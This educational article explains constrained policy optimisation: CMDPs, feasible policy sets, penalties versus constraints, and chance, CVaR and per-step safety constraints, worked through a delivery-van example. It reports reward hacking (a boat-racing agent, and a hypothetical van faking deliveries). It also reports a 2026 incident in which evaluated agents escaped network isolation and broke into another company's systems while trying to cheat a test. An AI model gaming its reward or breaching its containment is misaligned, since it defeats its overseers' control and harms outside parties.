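# Constrained policy optimisation: maximising expected return within a restricted set of policies

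## Policies, returns and the set of allowed policies

Constrained policy optimisation is the search for the policy with the highest expected return among the policies that satisfy stated restrictions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the return is the total reward that comes from following it. Both terms belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and error. The restrictions usually stand for safety: an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a product must not damage itself or hurt the people working beside it. (With capitals, Constrained Policy Optimization is also the name of one particular algorithm from 2017, a member of the wider family.)

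The mathematics comes from operations research and predates the concern with learning machines. Derman and Veinott (1972), in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, gave an algorithm for minimising long-run average cost under constraints on how often each action occurs in each state. Eitan Altman later wrote the standard book on the subject. Communication networks were a main application, and Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes networks that carry voice, video and data together, each with its own bounds on delay, loss and throughput. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning then adopted the framework, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call it the prevalent formalism of their field.

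### States, actions and policies

Reinforcement learning models an agent interacting with an environment, which is everything the agent acts on. At each step, the agent chooses an action and receives an observation from the environment. The observation may not reveal the environment's whole state, but Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that authors often simplify by assuming it does. The resulting model is a Markov decision process (MDP).

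A Markov decision process (MDP) has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward for each transition, and a distribution over starting states. For a delivery van, the state could record the van's location, its fuel level and the parcels still on board. The actions are the roads it can take next, the transition rule accounts for traffic and breakdowns, and the reward is the fee for each parcel that arrives. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters, such as a slow puncture from this morning.

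A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each state s. For example, in the state "at the depot with a full tank", a policy might assign probability 0.7 to the ring road and 0.3 to the old road. A policy is deterministic if it puts probability 1 on a single action in each state, and stationary if it applies the same rule at every step. The policy space Π is the set of all stationary policies. If there are two actions, one number between 0 and 1 for each state specifies the policy, so Π is a line segment with one state, a square with two, and a ten-thousand-dimensional cube with ten thousand.

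### Return, and the problem without constraints

The return of one run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the van earns 6 on every trip, without end, and γ is 0.9. The first fee counts as 6, the second as 5.4, the third as 4.86, and the series adds up to 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60. Without discounting, the sum would grow forever, and two policies that earn something on each trip would both have infinite returns. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this as the reason for treating tasks with no natural end differently. A plain sum is enough for a task that does end, such as a single delivery.

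Traffic and the policy's own randomness make the return vary from run to run, so the quantity to maximise is its average, the expected return J(π) = E_π[R]. The ordinary problem of reinforcement learning is then

max J(π) over all π in Π.

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this the risk-neutral criterion because it depends only on the average return. They reproduce an example from Matthias Heger with two policies. The first has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst case of 44 + 2γ. The second has an expected return and a worst case of 310 + 2γ. Under the risk-neutral criterion, the first policy is better because its expected return is one unit higher, even though its worst case is much lower.

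### The problem with constraints

One response is to change what is maximised, for instance by ranking policies by their worst case. The constrained criterion leaves the expected return in place and adds conditions. In García and Fernández's notation it reads

max E_π(R) over π in Π, subject to hᵢ ≤ αᵢ for every constraint i,

where hᵢ is some function related to the return and αᵢ is a threshold. (The inequality may also point the other way.) Each condition strikes some policies out of Π. The policies that survive all of them form a smaller set Γ, the feasible set, and the problem becomes

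max E_π(R) over π in Γ.

This second form is more useful because it shows that the objective is unchanged and we only search a smaller set of policies. In their survey, García and Fernández divide safe methods into those that alter the optimisation criterion and those that alter exploration. They concede that the constrained criterion might belong in the second group, since the return is still what is maximised, but they put it in the first because they consider that adding constraints transforms the criterion enough.

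Because Γ is a subset of Π, the best return in Γ cannot exceed the best return in Π. Relaxing a threshold cannot lower the best return in Γ, because every policy that was feasible before is still feasible.

What hᵢ measures is open. García and Fernández list constraints on the expected return itself, on its variance, and on the chance of being able to get back to the starting state, among others. The version that most later work adopts puts the restriction on a separate signal. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is an MDP with one or more cost functions C₁, …, Cₘ and a limit dᵢ for each. A cost function works just like a reward: it attaches a number to each transition, for example 1 if the van crashes and 0 if it does not. Every policy therefore has an expected discounted cost as well as an expected return,

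Jᵢ(π) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

and the feasible set is

Γ = { π in Π : Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, m }.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, and Kushwaha and colleagues both define the problem this way, each with their own symbol for Γ. Achiam and colleagues point out that, under mild technical conditions, some stationary policy is among the best of all policies for a CMDP, including those that change their rule over time, so it is enough to consider stationary policies. Kushwaha and colleagues also assume that Γ contains at least one policy.

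### A delivery with two routes

The smallest interesting case has one state, a van at the depot with a parcel, and two actions, a fast route and a slow route. The fast route pays 10 and causes a crash with probability 0.2, while the slow route pays 6 and never causes a crash. Crashes don't change the fee, so the reward doesn't reflect them. Each crash instead counts as 1 towards the constraint, which limits expected crashes to 0.05 per delivery.

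A policy here is one number, the probability p of taking the fast route, so Π is the interval from 0 to 1. The expected return is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p, and the expected cost is 0.2p. The constraint 0.2p ≤ 0.05 gives p ≤ 0.25, so Γ is the interval from 0 to 0.25. The return rises with p, so the best feasible policy is p = 0.25, which takes the fast route a quarter of the time and has an expected return of 6 + 4 × 0.25 = 7.

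| Probability of the fast route | Expected return | Expected crashes | In Γ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | yes |
| 0.25 | 7 | 0.05 | yes, at the limit |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.10 | no |
| 1 | 10 | 0.20 | no |

Without the constraint the answer would be to drive fast every time and earn 10. The constraint costs 3 per delivery.

The best feasible policy in this example is random. An ordinary finite MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but a CMDP may not. Of the two deterministic policies here, "always slow" earns 6 and leaves the whole crash allowance unused, while "always fast" crashes at four times the allowed rate. Only a policy that mixes the two routes can use the allowance exactly, and it does so only on average, since each fast trip is as dangerous as any other. In 100 deliveries under the best policy, the van takes the fast route about 25 times and crashes about 5 times.

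For any limit d between 0 and 0.2, the best return is 6 + 20d, so halving the limit from 0.05 to 0.025 lowers it to 6.5. Above 0.2 the constraint has no effect. García and Fernández name the choice of threshold first among the drawbacks of constrained criteria, since a badly chosen one makes the criterion too permissive or too restrictive. Constraints can also conflict. If the expected return must also be at least 8, p must be at least 0.5, but the limit of 0.05 requires p to be at most 0.25, so Γ is empty.

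The limit also has to match the way costs add up. If the van makes deliveries for ever and γ is 0.9, a steady policy has an expected discounted crash count of 0.2p / (1 − 0.9) = 2p. To keep the same Γ, the limit on that sum has to be 0.5. A designer who kept the limit at 0.05 would allow the fast route only 2.5% of the time.

### Three ways to mark out Γ

When costs and limits define Γ, a policy is feasible if its expected costs stay within the limits. Deciding whether a policy belongs to Γ therefore requires knowing or estimating its consequences. In the delivery example, that means knowing the crash probability. If it were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the policy that takes the fast route a quarter of the time would cause an average of 0.075 crashes per delivery, making it infeasible even though the policy itself had not changed.

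A designer can instead list the actions permitted in each state. Γ then contains the policies that give every other action probability zero. Kushwaha and colleagues describe several such systems: a robot whose joint torque may never exceed what its motors can bear, a car that must always keep a minimum distance, and a treatment policy with a filter that rejects prescriptions when the dose is too high. Such a rule is easy to check one action at a time, provided that somebody knows which actions are dangerous in which states. However, a list of permitted actions can't limit the fast route to a quarter of the time. It can only allow the route or ban it, and a ban leaves only p = 0 in Γ, with a return of 6.

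It is also possible to draw Γ around a policy that is already known, such as the habits of an experienced driver, and to allow only policies within some distance of it. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same actions it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ),

that is, the average under p of the logarithm of how much likelier each action is under p than under q. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. To compare two policies one computes it in each state and averages over the states that one of the policies visits.

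Suppose the experienced driver takes the fast route 10% of the time and a new policy takes it 25% of the time. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.25 log(0.25/0.10) + 0.75 log(0.75/0.90), or about 0.092. In the other direction it is about 0.072. Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. The divergence of the new policy from the old is infinite if the new policy gives some probability to an action to which the old one gives none. If the experienced driver never took the fast route, any finite limit on this divergence would therefore forbid that route.

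With the 10% driver as the reference policy and a divergence limit of 0.05, Γ runs from about p = 0.02 to p = 0.21. The best policy in Γ has an expected return of about 6.8 and stays under the crash limit because the reference driver is cautious. The distance constraint does not take crash probability into account, so the safety of the allowed policies depends on the reference policy. If the reference driver takes the fast route half of the time, the same divergence limit excludes every policy below about p = 0.34, and every policy in Γ exceeds the crash limit of 0.05.

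The three kinds of restriction can be used in any combination. Achiam and colleagues require each new policy to respect cost limits and to lie within a small distance of the previous one. This distance limit, known as a trust region, is re-centred on the latest policy at every update, so it limits the size of each step but does not tie the final policy to a fixed reference.

### The restriction that is already there

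Large problems have too many states to store a separate rule for each, so in practice the policy is a neural network with a fixed design and adjustable weights. The search covers only the set N of policies that some setting of the weights can produce. N is a subset of Π, so reinforcement learning with such networks already works with a restricted set of policies. Memory, computing time and the engineer's habits determine which policies N contains. For example, a network with no input for the weather has to drive the same way in fog as in sunshine, but this restriction does not rule out driving fast in both.

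A constrained method therefore searches the overlap of N and Γ, where the best policy can have a lower return than the best policy in Γ. If the van's network can output only a definite choice of route, N contains just two policies, p = 0 and p = 1. Only p = 0 is feasible, so the best attainable return falls from 7 to 6.

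## Why restrict policies instead of adjusting the reward

A designer who wants fewer crashes could leave Π unchanged and subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every crash. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm could then maximise the adjusted reward. The four arguments for restricting the policies instead concern the size of the penalty, harm during training, errors in the reward, and limits that the designer has no right to trade away. Not all of these arguments support the same kind of restriction.

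### A fixed penalty is hard to set

With a penalty of λ per crash, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.2λ on average and the slow route is worth 6. At λ = 19 the fast route is worth 6.2, so the best policy takes it every time. At λ = 21 it is worth 5.8, so the best policy never takes it. At exactly 20 the routes are worth the same and all policies tie, from always slow to always fast. The limit of 0.05 crashes picked out the policy that drives fast a quarter of the time, and no fixed penalty does that. (Nor would any other reward on the same states and actions, because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy among its best.)

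The right penalty also depends on the rest of the reward. Suppose the designer chooses a penalty of 21, the van drives slowly, and then the fee for the fast route rises from 10 to 12. The fast route is now worth 12 − 4.2 = 7.8, so the best policy takes it on every trip and breaks the limit of 0.05 crashes per delivery. If the designer had imposed that limit directly as a constraint, it would not have needed to change when the fee rose.

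Achiam and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a simulated four-legged robot in their Ant-Circle task. The robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay inside a safe region narrower than that circle. There are no walls, so the boundary affects the robot only through a cost, which counts the steps spent outside and adds a learned estimate of the chance of leaving soon. The researchers used an unconstrained algorithm to train robots on the reward minus this cost, multiplied by a fixed coefficient of 1, 5 or 50. With a coefficient of 1, the robots maximised reward but incurred very large costs. With a coefficient of 5, they kept the cost down but never learned to earn any reward. The researchers' constrained algorithm, CPO, calculates a new penalty at every update, and brought the cost close to the limit while still earning reward.

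The experiment covers only one task and three penalty coefficients, and it comes from the paper that introduced the competing method, CPO. A coefficient between 1 and 5 might have produced an acceptable robot, but finding it would have taken more training runs. The designer would also have had to judge each run by whether its cost came out near an acceptable level, which amounts to having a limit in mind all along. The experiment is good evidence that the usable range of penalties can be narrow. Since CPO also uses penalties, the problem is that the penalty was fixed in advance.

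### Harm before learning ends

A system that learns by trial and error tries many bad policies before it finds a good one. García and Fernández therefore define safe reinforcement learning to cover the learning process as well as the finished policy. They point out that most exploration methods ignore risk. A common one, ε-greedy, usually takes the action that currently looks best, but takes a random action with some small probability ε. If the system controls a physical machine, a random action may damage the machine or injure somebody nearby.

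A penalty for crashes does not solve this, because the van learns about the penalty by crashing. The van has to take the fast route 100 times, and crash about 20 times, to estimate the route's crash probability of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.04. The limit allows 20 crashes in 400 deliveries, so the van could stay within it by spreading out the fast trips. But planning that schedule requires a fair idea of the crash probability beforehand.

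The same objection applies to some constraints. A ban on the fast route protects people from the first trip, but enforcing a limit on expected crashes requires data from crashes. *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a survey of methods that learn without a model of their environment, acknowledges that such a learner will inevitably violate its constraints, because it has no prior knowledge and has to experiment. Achiam and colleagues saw this in Ant-Circle with a method that adjusts the penalty during training. The robot roughly respected the limit for about 350 iterations, then learned to run, and the cost rose sharply before the penalty could adjust. The method usually ended with a policy that satisfied the constraint, which is good enough for a simulated robot but not for a robot arm that works beside people.

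A learner can cause harm during training, which is a reason to restrict every policy it tries, not only the final one. This reason is much weaker if all the training takes place in simulation.

### A reward that is right only for familiar behaviour

Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they optimise an imperfect proxy reward. They have usually checked the proxy against behaviour they have already seen, but maximising it may lead to behaviour that nobody has seen, for which the proxy may not match their aim. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions an old example in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course.

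The van could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose it earns its reward whenever its computer registers a delivery, and it can register one for the full fee of 10 without leaving the depot. The experienced driver never did this, so the designer had no chance to notice. A policy that always registers false deliveries has a return of 10 and an expected cost of zero. It is therefore feasible under any limit on crashes, and no feasible policy earns more.

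The designer can easily stop rewarding false deliveries, but only after someone discovers the trick, and the change fixes only that trick. A limit on the KL divergence from the experienced driver's policy would have excluded the trick without anyone having to anticipate it, because the driver never used it.

Such a restriction also excludes good new behaviour. If a safer and quicker road opened last month, the experienced driver has never used it either, so the restriction excludes it. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how fast the proxy loses accuracy as behaviour becomes less familiar, which differs between problems and has to be measured. Errors in the reward are a reason to stay near known behaviour or to list the permitted actions, but they are a weak reason to add a cost and a limit, as the crash limit's failure here shows.

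### Limits that are not for the designer to trade

Some limits come from the law or from the system's owner. New York State, for example, must file a tax warrant against a debtor before issuing a levy, an order requiring a bank or other third party to hand over the debtor's money. Suppose a program that recommends collection actions were penalised $500 for each levy without a warrant. It would still recommend an unlawful levy whenever the expected collection exceeded $500. A penalty larger than any possible debt would prevent these levies, but it would be equivalent to a ban.

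The system that IBM built for the state's tax department treats such rules as restrictions on the policy (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010, *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). About 300 legal and business rules determine which actions are allowed for each taxpayer. One forbids a levy without a warrant, and another forbids a collection letter to anyone with an active promise to pay within 30 days. The system then chooses among the remaining actions.

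It also has to stay within the staff's working hours. A phone call takes an estimated 0.14 hours and a field visit 0.625 hours, and in Abe and colleagues' example figures, the call centre has 225 hours a day. Unlike the discounted costs of a standard CMDP, these limits apply to the whole population of taxpayers at each point in time, because the department can't make up for too many calls today with fewer calls next year.

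The learning procedure alternates between two steps. A statistical model uses past cases to estimate the long-run value of each action for each group of similar taxpayers. Then a linear program, a standard method for optimising a sum under linear limits, assigns actions to the groups to collect the most money within the limits. The next round of estimates uses this assignment. This matters for warrants because they may bring in nothing at first. Their value comes from the levies they make possible later, so it depends on whether staff will have time for those levies.

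The system went live in December 2009. Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues (2012), in *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State*, report that collections of overdue tax rose by $83 million, or about 8%, in 2010, while the department issued 9% fewer warrants and 3% fewer levies. Collections had usually grown by 2 to 4% a year, so they credit the system with $40 to $50 million of the increase. The department and the company that built the system compared 2010 only with the year before, without a control group, though they note that staff shortages and an unusually good 2009 should have made 2010 harder. The result shows that a large organisation could put several hundred restrictions into a learning system and still find policies worth using, but it can't show that constraints outperform penalties, because nobody ran a version with penalties.

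The legal rules are more rigid than the limit on staff hours. The department could hire more people if the extra collections justified it, so a price per staff hour would make sense to its managers, but no such price exists for a levy without a warrant.

An owner also sets the boundaries of a test. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, agents running on OpenAI models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, largely because they were looking for ways to cheat on the evaluation. The incident illustrates why an agent needs limits that a test score cannot outweigh. It does not show that constrained policy optimisation would have prevented the break-in, and technical restrictions were already in place.

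### Objections

People can also get the constraint wrong. For example, a cost of 1 per crash treats a scratched bumper and a dead pedestrian as equally bad. In Ant-Circle, only the cost function defines the safe region, so CPO would have held the robot to a badly drawn boundary just as closely. A rule can also be correct for each action and still fail to account for their combined effect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model that worked unattended for long periods. Each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

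This objection is strongest when the designer doesn't trust the reward, because someone who cannot write a trustworthy reward may not be able to write a trustworthy cost either. Still, the constraint is often easier to write. A reward has to specify how much better or worse every outcome is than every other, while a constraint only has to separate the acceptable from the unacceptable. A clerk who has no idea what the best collection strategy would be can still recognise a levy made without a warrant. When the limit comes from the law, the designer does not have to invent it, but can easily make mistakes in translating it into rules that a computer can check.

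A restriction also lowers the van's return, from 10 per delivery to 7. But a penalty has to be above 20 to reliably keep the van within the limit, and the van then drives slowly on every trip and earns 6, which is 1 less than under the constraint. If the reward is a proxy, some of the return lost to the restriction was never worth having, such as fees for registering deliveries of parcels that nobody received.

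Experiments by Abe and colleagues suggest that when a limit is going to apply anyway, learning with it loses less reward than imposing it afterwards. They took two sets of marketing data, one on appeals for charitable donations and one from the department store Saks Fifth Avenue, and added limits on how many actions each department could take, which the original data lacked. They then compared learning under the limits with learning that ignored the limits and applied them only when assigning actions. Learning under the limits did better in the later rounds on both datasets. On the donation data, its final advantage was about 4% of the expected reward of the policy that had generated the data. These are estimates from historical records, not trials with real customers. Because both methods had to obey the limits in the end, the experiment doesn't measure how much the limits themselves reduce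 the reward.

 

A limit on average harm still permits some harm, so the van can crash under its best feasible policy without violating the constraint. The limit also doesn't determine who bears the risk. A fleet of four vans meets the limit of 0.05 if three always drive slowly and one always drives fast, but people along the fast van's route then face 0.2 crashes per delivery. Averages can also hide very bad outcomes. In Heger's example, the policy with the far lower worst-case return meets any minimum on expected return that the safer policy meets.

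A penalty has the same weakness because it is also averaged, so the weakness is a reason to choose the form of the constraint carefully rather than to go back to adjusting the reward. *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes between limits on the expected total cost, limits on the probability that the total exceeds a threshold, and limits that must hold at every step. The last kind is needed if even one crash is unacceptable.

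## What a constraint can require: averages, probabilities and every single step

A limit on average harm, a limit on the chance of any harm and a ban on harm at every step each produce a different Γ. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) collected seven forms of constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* and worked out how they relate. One form transforms into another if, for every version of the first, some version of the second has the same feasible set. One form is a conservative approximation of another if its feasible set lies inside the other's. Any policy that satisfies the approximation also satisfies the original, but the approximation may exclude some good policies.

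An episode is one run of steps t = 0, …, T, and Cₜ ≥ 0 is the cost at step t. For the van, an episode is a batch of 20 independent deliveries, and each crash has a cost of 1.

### Averages

The standard CMDP constraint limits the expected total cost:

E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ Cₜ ] ≤ d.

Wachi and colleagues say that constraints on expected cost are popular because expected cost has the same structure as expected return. If rewards and costs share a discount factor, the expected discounted sum of r + λC is the expected return plus λ times the expected cost, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can optimise a weighted sum of the two.

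In robotics, designers often mark a set U of unsafe states and limit the expected number of visits to it:

E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ in U) ] ≤ d,

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is the standard constraint with a cost of 1 in every unsafe state.

Both forms allow a policy to spread the cost over the episode in any way. Suppose the limit is one expected crash per batch, without discounting. The van can drive slowly for 15 deliveries and fast for the last 5, which gives 5 × 0.2 = 1 expected crash and the same average return of 7 as taking the fast route a quarter of the time. All the danger then falls on those last 5 deliveries. A limit on the expected cost at each step rules this out:

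E_π[Cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t.

With every dₜ at 0.05, the van can never take the fast route with a probability above 0.25.

Wachi and colleagues prove that both cumulative forms transform into the per-step form. They set the threshold at each step to the expected remaining budget, which is the limit minus what the policy has used so far, adjusted for discounting. But this remaining budget depends on the policy, so a designer can't write down the thresholds in advance. If the thresholds are fixed numbers that add up to the total budget, the per-step form is stricter.

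### The chance of any harm

An average can look small while harm is still likely. With 0.05 expected crashes per delivery, the chance of at least one crash in 20 deliveries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A joint chance constraint limits this probability directly:

P_π( sₜ in U for some t ) ≤ δ.

If δ is 5%, the van needs (1 − 0.2p)²⁰ ≥ 0.95, which gives p ≤ 0.0128. It can take the fast route on about 1.3% of deliveries, and its return falls from 7 to about 6.05, compared with 6 if the fast route is banned.

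This constraint is harder to optimise because most learning algorithms have to work out how a small change in the policy changes the constrained quantity. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) say in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that there was no explicit formula for this before their own earlier work. Researchers usually limit the expected number of visits to unsafe states instead, and a short proof shows why this is safe.

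Let K be the number of steps that an episode spends in unsafe states. If there are none, 1(K ≥ 1) and K are both 0. If there are some, 1(K ≥ 1) is 1 and K is at least 1. In every episode, therefore, 1(K ≥ 1) ≤ K, and averaging both sides over episodes gives

P(K ≥ 1) ≤ E[K].

A policy with at most δ expected unsafe visits therefore has a probability of at most δ of making any. This holds even if the visits are dependent, but only if the count is undiscounted. With γ = 0.9, a crash that is certain to happen on the twentieth delivery adds only 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, to the discounted sum.

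For the van, limiting expected crashes to 0.05 per batch gives p = 0.0125 instead of 0.0128, so the approximation barely changes the result. The approximation is poor when unsafe visits come in long runs. If a robot falls into a ditch in one episode out of 100 and stays there for 50 steps, its chance of entering an unsafe state is 0.01, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5.

Chen and colleagues bound how much return the approximation can lose. An episode has at most T + 1 unsafe visits, so every policy that meets the chance constraint has at most δ(T + 1) expected unsafe visits. The best return under the chance constraint therefore lies between the best returns under limits of δ and δ(T + 1) expected visits. For the van, those limits are 0.05 and 1 crash per batch, which give a wide interval of 6.05 to 7 per delivery. The interval usually narrows as δ approaches zero, although Chen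 and colleagues point out that its width also depends on the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which may itself change with δ.

The chance constraint limits only the probability of at least one crash, so a policy can crash again after the first without violating it. Suppose the van takes the fast route with probability 0.25 on the first delivery. If it crashes, it takes the fast route on all 19 remaining deliveries; otherwise, it takes the slow route. Its chance of at least one crash is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which meets the limit. It earns an average of 6.24 per delivery, compared with 6.05 for the steady policy, but causes 0.24 expected crashes per batch instead of 0.05.

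The chance constraint also depends on the length of the episode. A van that takes the fast route on 1.28% of its deliveries has a 5% chance of crashing within 20 deliveries, but an even chance of crashing within about 270. Over an endless series, every steady policy with p above zero eventually crashes. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, therefore measure safety by how fast the probability of survival decays:

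lim (1/n) log P(no unsafe state in the first n steps), as n grows.

For the van this rate is log(1 − 0.2p), which is about −0.051 at p = 0.25 and −0.0026 at p = 0.0128. In their method, an emergency controller maximises the rate against the worst actions the regular controller could take, while the regular controller minimises average running cost. A higher rate postpones failure, but only a rate of zero can prevent it.

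### Limits that hold in every episode

A designer can require the total cost to stay within the budget with probability one:

P_π( Σₜ γᵗ Cₜ ≤ d ) = 1.

Suppose the van must never crash more than once in a batch. If its only state is "at the depot", it has to drive slowly every time, because any positive p leaves some chance of two crashes. If the state also records whether the van has crashed in the current batch, it can drive fast until the first crash and slowly after that. This policy never crashes twice and earns 6.99 per delivery, compared with 7 for the policy that takes the fast route a quarter of the time, which crashes at least twice in 26% of batches.

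Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turn this idea into a general method. They add the remaining budget z to the state and update it after every step:

z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − Cₜ) / γ.

The update divides by γ because discounting makes later costs count for less, so the same remaining budget covers more of them. Without discounting, the update is plain subtraction. The method then replaces the ordinary reward with a penalty of n at every step where z is negative. Because costs are never negative, a policy that has overspent can't recover its budget.

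If the penalty were infinite, any policy with a positive probability of overspending would have an infinitely bad expected return, so an optimal policy with a finite expected return would respect the budget with probability one. In practice the penalty, n, has to be finite. Sootla and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows. On a simulated double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs. Some of these episodes returned at values of 10,000 and more, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

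They applied the method to three standard learning algorithms on a task in which a pendulum has to swing upright while avoiding a range of unsafe angles. They trained each version five times and tested each trained policy on 100 episodes. All the test episodes stayed within the budget. CPO and versions of the algorithms that limited only the average cost produced some episodes that exceeded it. (Five hundred clean episodes can't establish a probability of one. A true violation rate of 0.5% would produce such a record about 8% of the time.)

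On the double pendulum, the average limit led to policies that favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. When the state didn't include the remaining budget, the method became too cautious and left part of the budget unused. In a more complex navigation task, a few episodes still exceeded the budget, and average performance was worse than under the average limit. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training.

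The strictest form limits the cost at every step with probability one:

P_π( Cₜ ≤ dₜ ) = 1 for every t.

A per-step constraint with a changing threshold can express a speed limit that differs from one stretch of road to the next. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability-one budget can also be rewritten in this form, with the remaining budget as the threshold at each step. That threshold depends on the episode's history, so the policy again needs memory. If a crash has a cost of 1 and every threshold is below 1, the van can never take the fast route.

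Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, aim for safety at every step without knowing the safe actions in advance. Their algorithm estimates how safe the current policy will remain and caps each action's value at this estimate, so more reward can't make up for an action's danger. They prove that in problems with finitely many states and actions, the policy stays safe once learning has converged. In tests with neural networks, they report near-zero violations.

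### The spread and the tail of outcomes

A limit on the variance of the return, Var(R) ≤ α, is common in finance, where large swings in either direction matter, but variance is a poor measure of danger. García and Fernández object that it penalises unusually good results as much as bad ones and can underestimate the risk from rare, severe events. For a single delivery, the variance of the van's fee is 16p(1 − p). A limit of 3 allows every p up to 0.25, but also every p from 0.75 to 1. If the van always drives fast, its fee is always 10, so the variance is zero even though the crash probability is 0.2.

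Tail measures look only at the bad end of the distribution. Let X be the total cost of an episode. The value-at-risk at level α, or VaR, is the smallest number that X stays at or below with probability at least α. Requiring it to be at most d is the same as requiring

P(X > d) ≤ 1 − α.

The joint chance constraint is the special case in which X counts unsafe visits and d is zero. The conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average of X over the worst 1 − α share of episodes:

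CVaR_α(X) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(X − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

CVaR is never smaller than the VaR at the same level, so limiting CVaR is a conservative way to impose the same limit on VaR. It also takes into account how bad the bad episodes are, which a chance constraint does not.

| Van's policy over 20 deliveries | Return per delivery | Expected crashes | Chance of any crash | Mean crashes in the worst 5% of batches |
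|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast 25% of the time | 7 | 1 | 64% | 3.4 |
| Fast 1.28% of the time | 6.05 | 0.05 | 5% | 1.02 |
| Fast 25% of the time on the first delivery, then slow, but always fast after a crash | 6.24 | 0.24 | 5% | 4.8 |
| Fast until the first crash, then slow | 6.99 | 0.99 | 99% | 1 |
| Always slow | 6 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The policy that drives fast until its first crash does well on the tail measure but very badly on the chance of any crash. The right measure depends on whether the designer can tolerate one crash per batch.

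*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO to VaR constraints and gives worst-case bounds on how much each update can reduce the return or violate the constraint. The name refers to Cantelli's inequality, which uses only the mean and variance of a quantity to bound the probability of it exceeding its mean by a given amount. This bound can be well above the true probability. For the van that drives fast a quarter of the time, the bound on the chance of four or more crashes is 9.5%, while the true chance is 1.6%.

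CVaR limits can still allow many violations of a budget. When Sootla and colleagues compared CVaR limits with Sauté RL, the CVaR limits failed on a robot-arm task. They did fairly well in navigation, but a significant number of episodes still went over budget.

A utility constraint covers several of these forms at once. It limits the expected value of some function g of the total cost: E[g(X)] ≤ 0. With g(X) = X − d it is the ordinary limit on average cost, and with g(X) = 1(X > d) − δ it limits the probability of exceeding d. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, choose the excess over a budget b:

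E[ max(X − b, 0) ] ≤ 0.

The excess over b is never negative, so its average can be zero only if X stays within b with probability one. Learning with an exact limit of zero is difficult, so the algorithm allows a small tolerance. It therefore limits the average excess, and an episode that exceeds the budget by 20 counts ten times as much as one that exceeds it by 2.

The experiments tested this constraint on a simulated car that has to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a cost budget of 25. All but the simplest version included the running total of costs in the state. Some versions were trained with one fixed budget, and others with many budgets so that a designer could choose one afterwards. Each version had five training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run.

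| Constraint and training | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, fixed budget, no running total in the state | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Average cost, fixed budget | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Excess cost, fixed budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average cost, varied budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess cost, varied budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

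All five versions kept their mean cost below 25, so they satisfied the ordinary average constraint. Adding the running total to the state did not by itself reduce the number of episodes over budget, but changing the constraint reduced it sharply. That change lowered the return by 18% with a fixed budget and by only 2% with varied budgets, although about one episode in eleven still went over budget when budgets varied. These figures come from a single task and from the paper that proposed the method. The paper acknowledges that it offers little theory to explain why the method works as well as it does.

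### Rules about the order of events

Some restrictions don't limit an amount. New York's rule that a levy requires an earlier warrant is about the order of two actions. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, with operators such as G for "always" and F for "eventually". G ¬crash says that the van never crashes, and F delivered says that the parcel eventually arrives. The tax rule is

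(¬levy) W warrant,

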